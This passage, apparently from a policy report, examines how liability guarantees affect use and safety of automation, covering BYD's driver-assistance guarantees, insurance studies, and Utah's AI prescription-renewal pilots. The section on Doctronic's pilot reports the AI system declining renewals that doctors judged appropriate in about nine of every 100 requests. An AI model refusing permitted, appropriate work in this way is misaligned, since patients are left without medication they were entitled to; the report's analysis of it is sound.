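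On 9 July 2025, BYD promised to cover all losses when a car with its God's Eye driver-assistance system parks itself in China (Yicai Global, 2025). According to InsideEVs' translation of the terms, owners could claim directly from BYD instead of their insurer, so an accident would not raise the next year's premium. On 28 May 2026, BYD (2026) added one year of cover for a function that drives on city streets while the owner supervises. New buyers qualify, as do existing owners who upgrade their software. According to China Daily's *BYD offers to cover losses from assisted-driving accidents* (2026), the cover is free, has no upper limit and includes repairs, damage to other people's property and injuries.

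BYD says owners let their cars park themselves far more often after it promised to pay, but its figures are inconsistent. In July 2025 Yang Dongsheng, the head of its technology institute, said use had risen from 30–40 per cent to over 60 per cent, according to KrASIA's *BYD says it will stay the course on assisted and smart driving*. Ten months later, when the company launched the city guarantee, it said use had risen from 21 to 93 per cent and accident rates had stayed close to zero. EVMagz reported that Yang had put the current figure at 86 per cent only a week before that launch.

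The starting figures may come from different dates. Caijing's *比亚迪率先承诺为城市领航安全兜底 开创全民城市领航时代* (2026) gives 21 per cent as the initial level but does not date it. If use had already reached 30–40 per cent before July 2025, the guarantee cannot explain that part of the rise. The later figures may also measure different things, since the share of owners who use a feature can be much higher than the share of parking manoeuvres it performs.

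Even consistent figures would not isolate the effect of the guarantee. BYD introduced it with a software update, the largest in the company's history according to Deep News' *Li Yunfei* (2025), and owners may have preferred the new version. The fleet also grew, from just over 1 million cars with the system on the road in July 2025, as Electrek reported, to 3.15 million by the following May. About two thirds of the later owners were therefore new, and they may have been keener on automation from the start.

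City driving offers a rough comparison, because BYD did not guarantee it until 2026. Yang said in July 2025 that its use had grown from 10 per cent to 20–30 per cent. Use of this unguaranteed function therefore at least doubled, while use of guaranteed parking grew by a factor of between 1.5 and a little over 2. Parking gained more in percentage points, so the comparison supports an effect of the guarantee on that measure but not on proportional growth. Yang did not say whether both increases covered the same months.

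The promise to pay probably still had some effect. Gasgoo's *BYD "Underwrites" City Navigation* reports that many owners of cars with advanced assistance rarely use it outside motorways and are nervous about using it on complicated streets. Yang also said that drivers had become clearly more confident since the parking guarantee. But BYD collected all these numbers itself and used them to promote its cars, and nobody outside the company has measured how much of the increase came from the promise to pay.

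### The first payout for city driving

The city guarantee had its first test within two days. On the evening of 29 May 2026, a Denza Z9GT, from one of BYD's more expensive brands, scraped the car in front while driving itself in Shenzhen. Its owner, Ms Chen, said the system made no attempt to avoid the collision and that she braked herself as it happened. By the next afternoon, BYD had examined the case and agreed to pay. Gasgoo's *First Case of City Navigation Underwriting* (2026) describes this as probably the first time a Chinese carmaker has accepted the cost of an accident caused by its driving system.

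BYD covered the costs but did not take on legal responsibility. Under guidance from China's public security ministry and supreme court, the person at the wheel is the driver even when such a system is on, so Ms Chen still had a legal duty to watch the road. She would also have suffered any injuries from a worse crash herself, however much BYD paid for them.

The conditions also preserve some of the financial incentive to pay attention. Owners must pass a knowledge test in BYD's app before they first use the function, and the guarantee doesn't cover adaptive cruise control, lane centring or motorway navigation. After a crash, BYD inspects the car, usually within 24 to 48 hours. If it blames the driver, the owner must claim on ordinary insurance. Like Shavell's insurer that can observe care, BYD could use the car's records to refuse claims from drivers who were not paying attention. That would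 keep owners watchful only if they expected a refusal, and a company that wants publicity for a guarantee has reason to be generous with the first claims.

A guarantee that covers only the machine's mistakes could also discourage drivers from correcting them. If an owner grabs the wheel and then hits something, the accident may count as the owner's rather than BYD's. In the Shenzhen case, Ms Chen's braking triggered a request for her to take over, but BYD accepted that the system had still been driving. Had it refused, other owners would have had a reason not to brake.

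Gasgoo also cites figures for 2025 from the Chinese insurer PICC, which put the average loss in an assisted-driving accident at 47,000 yuan, 35 per cent more than in a conventional one. The difference could arise because inattentive drivers have more severe crashes, or equally because cars with such systems are newer and more expensive to repair. The average loss also does not measure how often these cars crash.

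Other Chinese carmakers offer weaker protection. Under most of their schemes, the owner claims on ordinary insurance first and the scheme then tops up the payment to a fixed limit, according to the motoring column *辅助驾驶进入“责任竞争”阶段，兜底机制需要看清细节和责任主体* (车市小喇叭, 2026). A month after BYD's announcement, the business that sells Huawei's driving software extended its scheme from one year to three and doubled the limit for damage to the car to 100,000 yuan. It also raised the price of the software from 32,000 to 36,000 yuan. A rise in uptake despite the higher price would be better evidence of a licence effect than a rise in the use of a free function, though buyers might still be responding to other improvements.

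### Features that intervene and features that drive

Whether extra use does harm depends partly on what the driver has to do. Automatic emergency braking, blind-spot warnings and lane-departure prevention act only when something goes wrong. Most people leave them on all the time and seldom notice them. Partial automation combines adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, with lane centring, which steers continuously. The driver switches it on and has little to do while it works, but must be ready to take over at any moment.

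Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2026), in *AI at the Wheel*, studied packages consisting mostly of features that intervene, plus adaptive cruise control. They matched records of every car registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018 with police accident reports. Because the data include cars that never crashed, the study avoids the problem that Maheshri and Winston had found in studies of crashes alone.

To account for careful people being more likely to choose safety equipment, Maheshri and colleagues compared versions of the same car model that got the equipment at different times. The most expensive version of the Acura MDX, for instance, got it in the 2015 model year, the middle version in 2018, and the basic version not at all. They checked whether accidents in each version fell, relative to the other versions, when it got the equipment.

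Single-vehicle accidents fell by 14 per cent and multi-vehicle accidents by 11 per cent. Fatal single-vehicle accidents fell by about a third, perhaps because a lane warning can wake a drowsy driver. The estimated change in fatal multi-vehicle accidents was close to zero but very uncertain, ranging from a 22 per cent fall to a 28 per cent rise. Riskier driving would hurt other motorists in these accidents, so the estimate doesn't rule out Peltzman's suspicion that protected drivers pass danger on to others.

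These estimates come from real roads, so they already include any change in how people drove. For the types of accident that became rarer, drivers did not cancel the whole benefit, which means f was above −1 on Evans's scale. But Maheshri and colleagues had no estimate of what the equipment would have achieved had behaviour stayed the same, so drivers may have cancelled none of the gain or half of it.

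They looked for extra driving and found no clear change. Their estimate is consistent with anything from about 4 per cent fewer miles per car to 12 per cent more. An increase in miles would not undermine the main result, which is measured in accidents per car, not per mile, but it would be the kind of licence effect that increases activity.

The design assumes that people did not choose a more expensive version just because it had gained the safety package. Maheshri and colleagues checked the income, age and family size of more than 200,000 owners and found only small differences in most respects. They also found that people who later bought equipped cars had had similar accident trends beforehand. A harder problem is that a carmaker may improve something else in the same version in the same year. If better headlights arrived with the package, the package's estimated effect would include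 the crashes that the headlights prevented.

Headlights made the evidence on partial automation harder to interpret. *IIHS-HLDI research finds little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes* (IIHS, 2024) summarises work by two American organisations, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and its sister body, the Highway Loss Data Institute. They first compared insurance claims. Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and emergency braking had 8 per cent fewer claims for damage to other people's property, but the partial automation system, ProPILOT Assist, brought no further reduction. In BMWs, warnings and braking were associated with a 13 per cent fall in these claims, and adding adaptive cruise control was associated with a 25 per cent fall. Lane centring again brought no measurable further reduction.

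In *Convenience or safety system?*, Cicchino (2024) then examined police reports from 17 states, because minor bumps in car parks might have hidden a benefit on motorways. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist ran into the car ahead 62 per cent less often than cars with no crash-avoidance equipment, compared with 49 per cent for Rogues with only warnings and emergency braking. ProPILOT Assist may not explain this advantage, which was the same on slow roads, where drivers would hardly use the system, and greatest in the dark. Rogues with the system were also more likely to have good headlights. She found no significant reduction in lane-departure crashes in BMWs.

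Cicchino also found a likely reason for the BMW result with adaptive cruise control. Those cars had a more capable version of emergency braking, so the extra benefit could have come from the braking rather than the cruise control.

The Texas and institute results are therefore compatible. Features that intervene, such as emergency braking, prevent accidents, but the institutes could not find an additional benefit from partial automation. This fits Evans's observation that drivers respond mainly to changes they can feel at the wheel. Partial automation makes it physically possible to look away from the road, while a driver with only emergency braking still has to steer and so cannot text through an ordinary journey.

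Even so, the missing benefit does not prove that people drove more riskily. The systems may do little for safety, or they may prevent some crashes while bored drivers cause a similar number of others. Neither organisation could tell whether a system was on at the time of a crash. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may be better. In a field study of Cadillac drivers that Cicchino cites, hard braking was less common with the system on than under manual control in similar conditions. Researchers would need to record drivers' attention to find out whether it falls by enough to cancel such gains.

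### Insurance laws and road deaths

American states changed their insurance laws at different times from 1970 onwards, so researchers could study the effects of insurance and liability rules separately from those of safety technology. Many states made liability insurance compulsory. By 1975, 16 had also adopted no-fault systems, an early case of a statute taking liability off the driver. Under these systems, each driver's own insurer pays for injuries whoever caused the crash, and victims can usually sue only if the harm is serious.

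Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, compared road deaths across all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. Most states that introduced no-fault laws, which limit lawsuits over accidents, had made insurance compulsory at the same time, so earlier studies had not separated the two effects. Cohen and Dehejia did so by comparing no-fault states with states that had only compulsory insurance. The limits on lawsuits were associated with about 6 per cent more road deaths, or 2,400 to 3,200 a year if applied to the whole country.

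To estimate the effect of insurance itself, the researchers studied people who bought it because the law changed. Comparing states with many and few uninsured drivers could have been misleading, because dangerous roads may lead more people to buy cover. Compulsory insurance reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of about 13 per cent. The researchers estimated that each percentage-point reduction increased road deaths by 2 per cent.

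That is a surprisingly large response. If the newly insured drivers, one per cent of all drivers, had been about as dangerous as everyone else, they would have accounted for roughly one per cent of deaths. They would have had to become three times as dangerous to raise the total by 2 per cent. Uninsured drivers are probably more dangerous than average, which makes the figure easier to believe, but it is still high.

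The two estimates imply that making insurance compulsory should have raised deaths by about 5 per cent. But when Cohen and Dehejia measured the effect of the laws on deaths directly, the laws appeared to raise deaths in some analyses and lower them in others, depending on the years and enforcement measures included. They suggest that people who stayed uninsured, now illegally, drove more carefully to avoid attention. The evidence that insurance makes drivers less careful is therefore stronger than the evidence that compulsory insurance increases deaths overall.

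Studies of no-fault insurance also conflict. Elisabeth Landes found in 1982 that it increased deaths, but Paul Zador and Adrian Lund repeated her analysis with more years of data and found the opposite. Two other studies found no significant effect. *The Incentive Effects of No Fault Automobile Insurance*, by David Cummins, Richard Phillips and Mary Weiss, covered 1982 to 1994 and again linked no-fault to higher fatal accident rates. Cohen and Dehejia improved on this work by separating the two laws, but when they restricted the comparison to the few years around each change in the law, the effect shrank and could have been due to chance.

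No-fault laws protected people from lawsuits over their own driving. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is closer to the case of automation because it protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how an authorised car drives itself. The Act therefore removes a responsibility that remains when BYD pays for damage. Its effect on uptake would be informative because cheaper repairs could not explain a rise after such a change.

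### Whether drivers think about their insurance

More direct evidence of moral hazard comes from Israel, where many employers provide car insurance as a benefit, so employees don't choose their own level of cover. Weisburd's *Identifying moral hazard in car insurance contracts* (2015) used records from 2001 to 2008. Each $100 reduction in what an accident would cost the driver raised the probability of an accident by 1.7 percentage points, about a tenth of the 16.3 per cent average.

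But insurers' records count claims, which can rise even if driving stays the same, because a driver with good cover may report a dented door that another driver would pay to fix privately. In *Re-examining Moral Hazard under Inattention*, Jin (2023) avoided this problem by working with a ride-hailing company and using sensors in its drivers' phones to detect when they held the phone while the car was moving. Each additional 2.3 metres per mile driven while holding the phone went with a 1 per cent higher accident rate.

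Jin detected no change in how much the drivers handled their phones when changes in state rules cut their insurance. They also did not handle their phones much less in rain or snow, when doing so was more dangerous. But when Jin texted a single warning to a random selection of the heaviest phone users, their phone use fell by a third on the first day and was still down by 15 per cent a month later.

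The warning also mentioned that passenger complaints could lead to suspension, so fear of losing work might explain part of the fall in phone use. But it also fell when drivers were on their way to pick up passengers, with nobody in the car to complain. Jin concludes that drivers were not thinking about the risk, and that people who do not think about a risk will not change their behaviour according to who pays for it.

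His result is weaker evidence against moral hazard than it first appears. The cuts reduced cover for drivers' own medical costs and for crashes where the other party couldn't pay, but the company's cover for harm to other people stayed almost unlimited throughout. The study therefore did not test what happens when drivers become liable for the people they hit.

A guarantee probably matters most when an owner is deciding whether to switch on city navigation for the first time, because they may well think about money then. It is less likely to affect reaching for a phone, which is a habit. BYD's promise could therefore increase use a good deal without making drivers any less attentive once the car is moving. If they do become less attentive, boredom may be a more important cause than the guarantee.

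### Insurers that watch the driver

Some American insurers offer a discount to customers who let a device record how they drive. NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* describes data on more than a million customers of one large insurer from 2012 to 2016. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) found that safer drivers were more likely to accept the device, and that those who accepted became 30 per cent safer while it was recording.

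The second effect matters more here because the same people drove differently when their insurer could observe how carefully they drove, as Shavell's theory predicts. But these drivers were volunteers, and the insurer had to offer large discounts to recruit them. Drivers who refuse a monitor may respond less, or may be the people whose driving most needs to change.

Partly automated cars can record far more than these devices did, including when the software was driving and when the person took over. With these records, a maker or insurer could pay for the software's errors and still charge more to drivers who don't supervise it attentively. This would answer much of the moral hazard objection to guarantees like BYD's, but owners would have to let the company that pays their claims monitor them continuously.

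### Discounts for letting the car drive

In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade began charging Tesla owners in Arizona about half its usual rate for each mile they travel with Tesla's Full Self-Driving system on. Despite its name, the system needs a driver to supervise it. Lemonade extended the offer to Oregon on 26 February. It reads the mileage directly from the car. It justifies the lower price by "what the data shows to be significantly reduced risk", according to Bloomberg's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026).

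InsideEVs said it was unclear what data Lemonade meant. Electrek noted that Tesla's own insurance business offers a much smaller discount, of up to 10 per cent. Insurers interviewed by Maheshri and colleagues thought it too early to reduce premiums even for ordinary driver assistance. Lemonade may have better information than its rivals, or it may accept thin profits to win customers. It will lose money if it has misjudged the risk, so its discount is better evidence than an advertisement, but a new insurer can bear losses for some time.

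The discount probably persuades few people to buy the software. NerdWallet's *Lemonade Auto Insurance Review 2026* says pay-per-mile cover usually costs a few cents a mile plus a base rate. At 6 cents a mile, a half-price discount saves 3 cents, so a driver would need to cover 3,300 automated miles a month to recover the $99 subscription. But for someone who already subscribes, every automated mile is cheaper than a manual one, including miles in heavy rain or through roadworks that they might otherwise have driven by hand.

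A discount tied only to whether the system is on therefore encourages use without directly encouraging care. This does no harm if the software is safer in all conditions, but Lemonade's price implies only that it is safer on average. If it is safer on motorways but less safe in roadworks, the discount encourages drivers to use it in both. An insurer could address this by varying the rate with the road and the weather, or by charging more when the driver looks away.

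### What the accounting still lacks

The formula for the change in accidents shows how careless people would have to become before a guarantee did net harm. Setting the change to zero gives the break-even accident rate for automated trips:

a1 = m − (N0/N1)(m − a0)

As before, m is the accident rate for manual trips, a0 is the accident rate for automated trips before the guarantee, and N0 and N1 are the numbers of automated trips before and after it.

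If BYD's figures are right, automated parking could cause scrapes far more often than it does now and still reduce the total as its use grows. Yang said that parking assistance causes scrapes and minor collisions at about one-fiftieth of the human rate. If people cause 50 scrapes per 100,000 manoeuvres and the software causes 1, a rise in use from 35 to 60 per cent, in line with BYD's more modest account, would cut total scrapes from about 33 to 21 per 100,000 manoeuvres. The automated rate could then rise more than twentyfold, to about 21 per 100,000, before the total returned to its old level. The conflict between BYD's usage figures hardly affects this conclusion, which depends heavily on the one-fiftieth figure. If owners park in the tightest spaces themselves, that figure will make the software look safer than it is.

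In city driving, a guarantee's effect on accidents depends on how safe the system was to begin with. The table assumes that a guarantee doubles use of the system and that manual driving causes 60 accidents per million trips.

| Automated rate before the guarantee | Break-even rate afterwards | Increase that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (one-sixth of manual) | 35 | 250% |
| 30 (half of manual) | 45 | 50% |
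| 54 (10% safer than manual) | 57 | 6% |
| 60 (no safer than manual) | 60 | None |

BYD's own figures would put it in the first row. According to ArenaEV, the company claims that cars using its driving software have one-sixth as many serious accidents as human drivers, measured by airbag inflations per 10 million kilometres. But people use such systems most on motorways, which are safer anyway. In the United States, according to Cicchino, interstates carried 26 per cent of miles driven in 2021 and had 10 per cent of crashes, so crashes per mile were about a third as frequent as on other roads. A system used only on interstates would therefore look about three times as safe as manual driving elsewhere, even if it prevented no crashes. The true figure for Chinese city streets could fall in any row.

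The size of any decline in attention is equally uncertain. At worst, drivers stop watching completely, and the danger then depends on how well the software drives alone. A car parking at walking pace can stop almost at once, so the worst case is probably mild. It could be much worse in city traffic, and an average accident rate doesn't show how much worse when drivers have stepped in thousands of times to prevent accidents. The formula also still leaves out extra trips and treats all accidents as equally bad.

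BYD could answer several of these questions with data it may already hold. Its guarantee covers city navigation but not motorway navigation, so it could compare how quickly the same owners take over in each, before and after the guarantee began, although the software upgrade would complicate the comparison. A better comparison may be possible from May 2027, when the first one-year guarantees run out. Each owner's year starts on the date they collected the car or installed the upgrade, so neighbours with the same model and software will lose their cover in different weeks. If BYD does not renew the guarantee, a fall in use as each one ends would measure its effect on adoption, and quicker takeovers would show that it had made drivers less attentive.

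## Medicine: who answers for the machine

In January 2026, Utah became the first American state to let an AI system renew prescriptions. Doctronic, a start-up founded in 2023, runs the system, which covers about 190 common drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Normally only a licensed prescriber can renew a prescription, so Doctronic needed the state's permission. That permission came with assurances about who would check the system and who would pay for its mistakes.

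### The terms of Utah's pilot

A patient proves their identity online, photographs the pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. If the system finds the renewal appropriate, it sends the pharmacy a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it refers the case to a doctor. The system may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. At launch Doctronic charged $4 per renewal, according to Medical Economics (2026).

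The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 although it is titled a draft. For the first 250 patients, a doctor had to approve each renewal before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors would check renewals after they reached the pharmacy, and from then on they would check a monthly sample of 5 to 10 per cent.

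The state later made the first phase stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs its own 250 reviewed prescriptions, and the office must approve the move to the second phase. The agreement sorts its drugs into at least nine classes. If those are the groups, doctors must approve at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list moves on. Doctronic had described the first phase this way since January. But Nolan (2026) reports in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs* that its co-founder Adam Oskowitz also said doctors would then sample 10 per cent of cases. His account leaves out the stage in between, when doctors check every renewal for another 1,000 patients.

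If doctors reviewed 250 renewals and found none dangerous, they would still know little about rare errors. The true rate of dangerous renewals could be as high as 1.2 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, which would mean 240 in 20,000. Later sampling is even weaker. If the system makes one dangerous error per 1,000 renewals and handles 1,000 a month, a 10 per cent sample has less than a one in ten chance of including a dangerous error in a given month.

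Utah also agreed not to enforce certain licensing and professional conduct rules while Doctronic keeps to the agreement. The promise covers the company and the doctors named on its prescriptions, as long as those doctors only lend their names and have no direct contact with patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the named doctor as the accountable practitioner behind each order and says the licensing standards for such doctors are "untouched". But the division that enforces those standards has promised in the agreement not to act. A doctor who only lends a name to the machine's renewals therefore has less reason to fear losing their licence than one who decides each renewal personally.

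Patients can still sue. Doctronic told Nolan that it had a malpractice policy covering the AI, and that the policy would hold the system to the same legal standards as a doctor. Insurance cannot impose those standards, because it pays only once somebody is liable or agrees to settle. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not yet decided whether a company behind an AI bears the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription.

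In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Mello (2026) argued that the pilot deserved serious analysis because many patients struggle to see a doctor and many long-term prescriptions hardly change, but also pointed out that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system. The state has since acted on this. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state medical board, lists a change to the terms "to clarify liability". The office now forbids companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and requires them to buy insurance or set money aside before they enrol any patients. The original agreement did not mention insurance among the company's obligations, so Doctronic may have bought its first policy by choice.

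### The doctors' objections

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Nolan that clinical decisions without proper physician oversight put patients at risk, and that even a small error rate could cause harm at scale. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's own medical board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board learned of the agreement only after the system went live. Its chair, Alan Smith, speaking for himself, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that officials had in effect said "you don't have a say in it".

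The consumer group Public Citizen supported the call for suspension. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, instead urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

Utah refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the system was already operating safely because a doctor still checked every renewal. The board, however, worried mainly about what would happen once doctors stopped checking. The assurance that doctors were overseeing the system helped keep it in use, as Ben Green would expect, although their checks were temporary by design. The officials added that the system would have to be shown to be safe before each new phase, and that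 they could cancel the pilot at any time.

The machine's errors also have to be compared with what happens without it. Doctronic argues that doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, and that some patients miss doses because they cannot get a renewal in time. If so, the system may ask more questions than the doctor it replaces. Mello pointed out that doctors use the expiry of a prescription to bring patients in and check for other problems, and a patient who renews by phone may not come. A count of wrong renewals would not include problems missed this way.

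### What the pilot has reported

Around the end of the pilot's third month, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a short review, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system had found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it planned to measure most of them in later phases.

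Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives fuller results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the rest they asked for more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate 97 per cent of the time. When the system declined to renew, doctors thought it too cautious in 31 per cent of cases.

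For every 100 requests, the system wrongly held back about nine renewals and recommended about two that neither doctor supported. It erred mostly on the side of caution, but the 97 per cent figure is generous because it counts a renewal as appropriate even if the first doctor wanted to know more. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic. Nolan had reported the company's claim that its system matched doctors' decisions 99.2 per cent of the time. That figure, which Doctronic cited in its proposal to the state, came from a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, not prescription renewals.

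Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medications. Patients would gain if the system learned to approve exactly the nine cases that doctors would have approved. But a looser threshold would probably also let through some bad renewals, and after the first phase no doctor would see those before they reached the pharmacy.

When Mello wrote in March, the state had no plans for an independent evaluation. It has since started one and removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Seven months after launch, doctors were still approving every renewal, so there is no evidence yet on how the system performs without that supervision.

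### How far the permission has spread

Mello warned Marketplace in June about scope creep, in which people agree to one use of AI in healthcare and soon find they have let in much more than they imagined. By then Utah had already allowed a second company, Legion Health, to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. As with Doctronic, the Utah Department of Commerce waived some licensing enforcement but not patients' right to sue.

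The Doctronic agreement rules out new prescriptions, but a pilot that the state approved in autumn 2026 allows them. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Nolla Health may use AI to give adults their first prescription for creams and other skin treatments for mild or moderate acne. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, doctors check a weekly sample. Two other companies received permission at about the same time, one for refills and one for pelvic floor exercises. Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026) reports that all three pilots could eventually run without human review. The state's slides for the medical board mention about 40 further proposals.

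This fits Mello's warning, but it does not show that the assurances caused the spread. Companies may have applied because they saw that Utah was willing. Most of the treatments are also low-risk, and a wrong acne cream does less harm than a wrong heart drug. The similar terms on which Utah gave each company permission, with full review at first and less later, are stronger evidence of a licence effect. Utah now has a standard package of assurances that makes the next approval easier to defend.

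It is less clear whether Doctronic may continue. Its first 12 months ended in late October 2026. The agreement allows one extension of up to a year, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it would have to decide on any continuation. The office has not listed an extension among its changes to the contract. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, pointed out in connection with Nolla that a state can waive only its own rules, so a prescribing system may still need approval from the federal Food and Drug Administration.

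### Whether the threat of a lawsuit makes doctors careful

Utah left patients free to sue, relying on the theory that people who may have to pay for harm take more care. Two studies of American medicine tested that theory and reached different conclusions.

*The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) examines five states that capped malpractice damages for pain and suffering and similar losses between 2003 and 2005: Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas. It uses hospital records to count preventable harms, such as infections from a tube in a vein or instruments left inside a patient after surgery, and compares the trend in these states with the trend in states that had not changed their law. Preventable harm rose gradually over several years after the caps, both for mistakes that often lead to lawsuits and for those that rarely do.

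Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, compared American soldiers and family members who could sue over negligent treatment with soldiers who could not. Soldiers on active duty could not sue if they were treated in a military hospital, but their spouses and children could, and so could soldiers treated in a civilian hospital. The study also used the closure of hospitals on military bases, which pushed soldiers into civilian care for reasons unrelated to their health. Immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5 per cent, with no measurable harm to patients. Frakes and Gruber call the evidence suggestive. It implies that some of what doctors do under threat of a lawsuit protects them without helping the patient.

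The results are easier to reconcile if liability affects both the extra tests a doctor orders for a particular patient and the effort a hospital puts into training, staffing and infection control for everybody. Military hospitals treated soldiers, who could not sue, and families, who could, often with the same staff and equipment. The hospitals therefore had reason to keep up their general safety work, and the soldiers would have benefited from it too. A damages cap, by contrast, reduced the damages for harming any patient. That would weaken the incentive to keep up general safety work, which would explain why safety declined slowly and why even mistakes that seldom reach court became more common.

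Neither study tested this explanation directly, and five states are a small sample. But the explanation suggests that the findings on caps are the better guide to automated medicine. A company that renews prescriptions by software makes its main safety choices once, for all its patients. If it expected to pay less for injuries, it might test less thoroughly or set a looser threshold, exposing all of them to more risk.

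### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

Doctors who work with AI must consider how a court would judge them if they followed or overruled its advice and the patient came to harm. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults of the kind who might serve on a jury. Each read about a doctor who received advice on a drug dose from an AI system, and whose patient was then harmed. The system recommended either the standard treatment or an unusual one, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice.

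When the AI recommended standard care, doctors who accepted the advice faced less blame than those who rejected it. But doctors who rejected an unusual recommendation and gave standard care got no similar protection. The participants therefore gave some weight to the AI's recommendation, as well as to whether the doctor had departed from normal practice.

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question about radiologists in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. Participants read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and decided whether the radiologist had failed in their duty to the patient. The table gives the percentage who sided with the patient.

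| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist got little protection when the AI made the same mistake, as the differences between the first two rows could be due to chance. The radiologist was judged much more harshly when the AI had been right. Information about how often the AI was wrong tended to soften these judgements.

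These results give a radiologist who thinks only of lawsuits a reason to avoid the tool, because it creates a record that can be used against them and offers little help. Once a hospital has installed it, they also have a reason to follow its warnings even when they look mistaken, because overruling a correct warning is dangerous in court, while following a false one usually leads to an extra scan. Liability could therefore reduce adoption and, where the tool is adopted, weaken the independent judgement that the human is there to provide.

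Dai and Singh (2025) reach a related conclusion with a theoretical model in *Artificial Intelligence on Call*. A doctor decides whether to consult an AI, knowing that its advice could affect the doctor's liability if the patient is harmed. The doctor may use it in straightforward cases, where it adds little, and avoid it in uncertain ones, where it could help most.

This evidence concerns what jurors might decide and how a doctor who weighs the legal risk might respond. Real juries hear experts and deliberate, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. Nobody appears to have run a direct test, which would randomly vary doctors' legal exposure and record how often they opened the tool and how often they overruled it.

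### A trial in which AI reduced the reading

A randomised trial in Sweden offers much better evidence on what happens to patients when doctors share work with a machine. In the country's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial, of about 106,000 women, compared this standard practice with a system in which AI first scored each image for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI marking suspicious areas.

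Interim results showed a 44 per cent cut in the radiologists' reading workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers et al., 2026) reported the full results. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms.

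Finding more cancers isn't automatically a benefit, because some would never have caused illness. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, which include cancers that screening missed. They were 12 per cent less common in the AI group. The difference was not statistically significant, but the result makes it unlikely that the lighter workload led to many more missed cancers.

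Some radiologists may have looked less carefully at images the AI had called low-risk. If they did, the AI's contribution more than made up for it, since the trial measured their combined performance. A human still read every image, and the AI decided only which ones needed a second reader. The trial therefore supports using automation to direct human attention but provides little evidence about removing human readers.

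### Clinicians misled by wrong output

The results are much less encouraging in experiments where researchers plant errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists gave the correct grade about 80 per cent of the time, and the most experienced about 82 per cent. When it was wrong, the figures fell to about 20 and 46 per cent.

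In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians diagnosed 73 per cent of cases correctly. Advice from a standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and advice from a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. Showing clinicians which parts of an X-ray had influenced the biased model did not significantly improve their accuracy.

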